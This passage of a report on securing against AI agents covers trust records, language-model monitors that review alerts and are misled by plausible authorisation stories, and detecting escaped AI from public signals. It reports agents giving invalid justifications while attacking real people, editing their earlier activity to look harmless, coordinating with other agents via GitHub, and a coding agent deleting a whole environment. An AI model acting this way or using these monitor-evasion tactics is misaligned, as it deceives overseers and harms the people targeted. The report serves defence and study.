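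A site would challenge the new visitor and might let the trusted one continue, but the decision also depends on how much money is at risk. At a 0.5% chance of fraud, the expected loss is 10 cents on a $20 order and $50 on a $10,000 transfer. A bank should therefore confirm the transfer with the customer, even if the visitor has a good record.

Trust is also a poor guide to rare behaviour. A record of 300 sessions without trouble is consistent with trouble in up to 1% of sessions. Attackers can build up trust by behaving well, and a hijacked agent may have earned its good record before it was hijacked. If the provider has changed the model, the earlier part of the record describes a different agent. A site could reduce an agent's trust after each major change, but honest agents would then face more challenges whenever their developers made major improvements.

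### Explanations that mislead a monitor

Monitors such as ADR use language models to read what an agent did and decide whether it was suspicious, so a convincing explanation can deceive them. In the simulated company, language models that reviewed alerts removed about 90% of the false alarms. But they closed every alert for 31–44% of the attacks that earlier stages had detected, so these attacks never reached an analyst.

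Attackers could make this worse. Direct commands to ignore an alert rarely worked, but plausible stories worked better, such as a program labelled as authorised by engineers for an urgent repair. One small model closed 22% of the remaining alerts after the attacker's first attempt and 56% within eight attempts. Gemini 4, a stronger model, closed 17% after one attempt and still 17% within four.

The largest improvement came from giving the model better alerts to review. In one simulation where Gemini 4 reviewed the alerts, the system found 37% of attacks when the detector had neither tuned rules nor risk passed between linked entities, and 67% when it had both. The false alarm rate was 3.3 a day in both cases. A smaller gain came from letting the model close an alert only if its risk score was below 0.9 and the model's stated confidence was at least 0.9. Over three simulations, this rule stopped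 the model from dismissing four attacks. The full system found 61% of attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks that depended on its decision. In a second set of simulations, it dismissed four of 23.

An agent may also mislead a monitor with its own reasoning. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often gave invalid justifications for concluding that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, and warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder.

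A monitor that accepted such reasoning would treat a real attack as part of an exercise. During the original incident, the agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. A monitor therefore needs records the agent can't change, and should give more weight to the agent's actions than to its explanations for them.

### Looking for out-of-control AI from public signals

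Companies can see their own agents' records, but governments and outside researchers usually can't. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues asked whether outsiders could use public information to detect an AI system that had escaped human control. They identified 12 kinds of evidence and prioritized conversations that users share online, signs of unexpected connections or copying between servers, and mismatches between what a system reports and what it does.

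Their support for anomaly detection, and the warning that a capable system could blend in, come from interviews with only three of the study's 14 experts. Another interviewee, a security engineer with detection experience, was more sceptical, saying that years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically had mostly failed and that patterns written by people had worked better.

The three experts considered output the most reliable evidence. Human attackers tend to do as little as necessary, while an AI might disguise an entire program when changing one function would be enough, or use state-level hacking skills on a trivial target. But ordinary agents can be excessively thorough too. Bollinger and colleagues describe an Amazon coding agent that deleted and rebuilt a whole environment when given a routine repair task, causing a 13-hour outage. Excess can therefore identify an agent that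 needs attention, but it doesn't show that the agent has escaped control.

One interviewee recommended watching connections to the companies that run the most advanced models, because an agent that depends on such a model has to contact them. But on an office network, legitimate agents make the same connections all day. Another interviewee argued that separating agents from people by technical traces would be "futile", and that defenders should watch both for the same harmful behaviour.

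A month after the study appeared, the AISI incident left several public traces of the kind the study's interviewees had suggested looking for. One expert had said that cooperating agents might leave recognisable patterns. In AISI's test, an agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind. The test conditions were unusually permissive, and AISI has found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

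People outside AISI noticed the malicious code, but not because they were looking for an out-of-control AI. The maintainer reviewed and rejected a proposed change, and a member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI and GitHub later contacted the users the model had interacted with.
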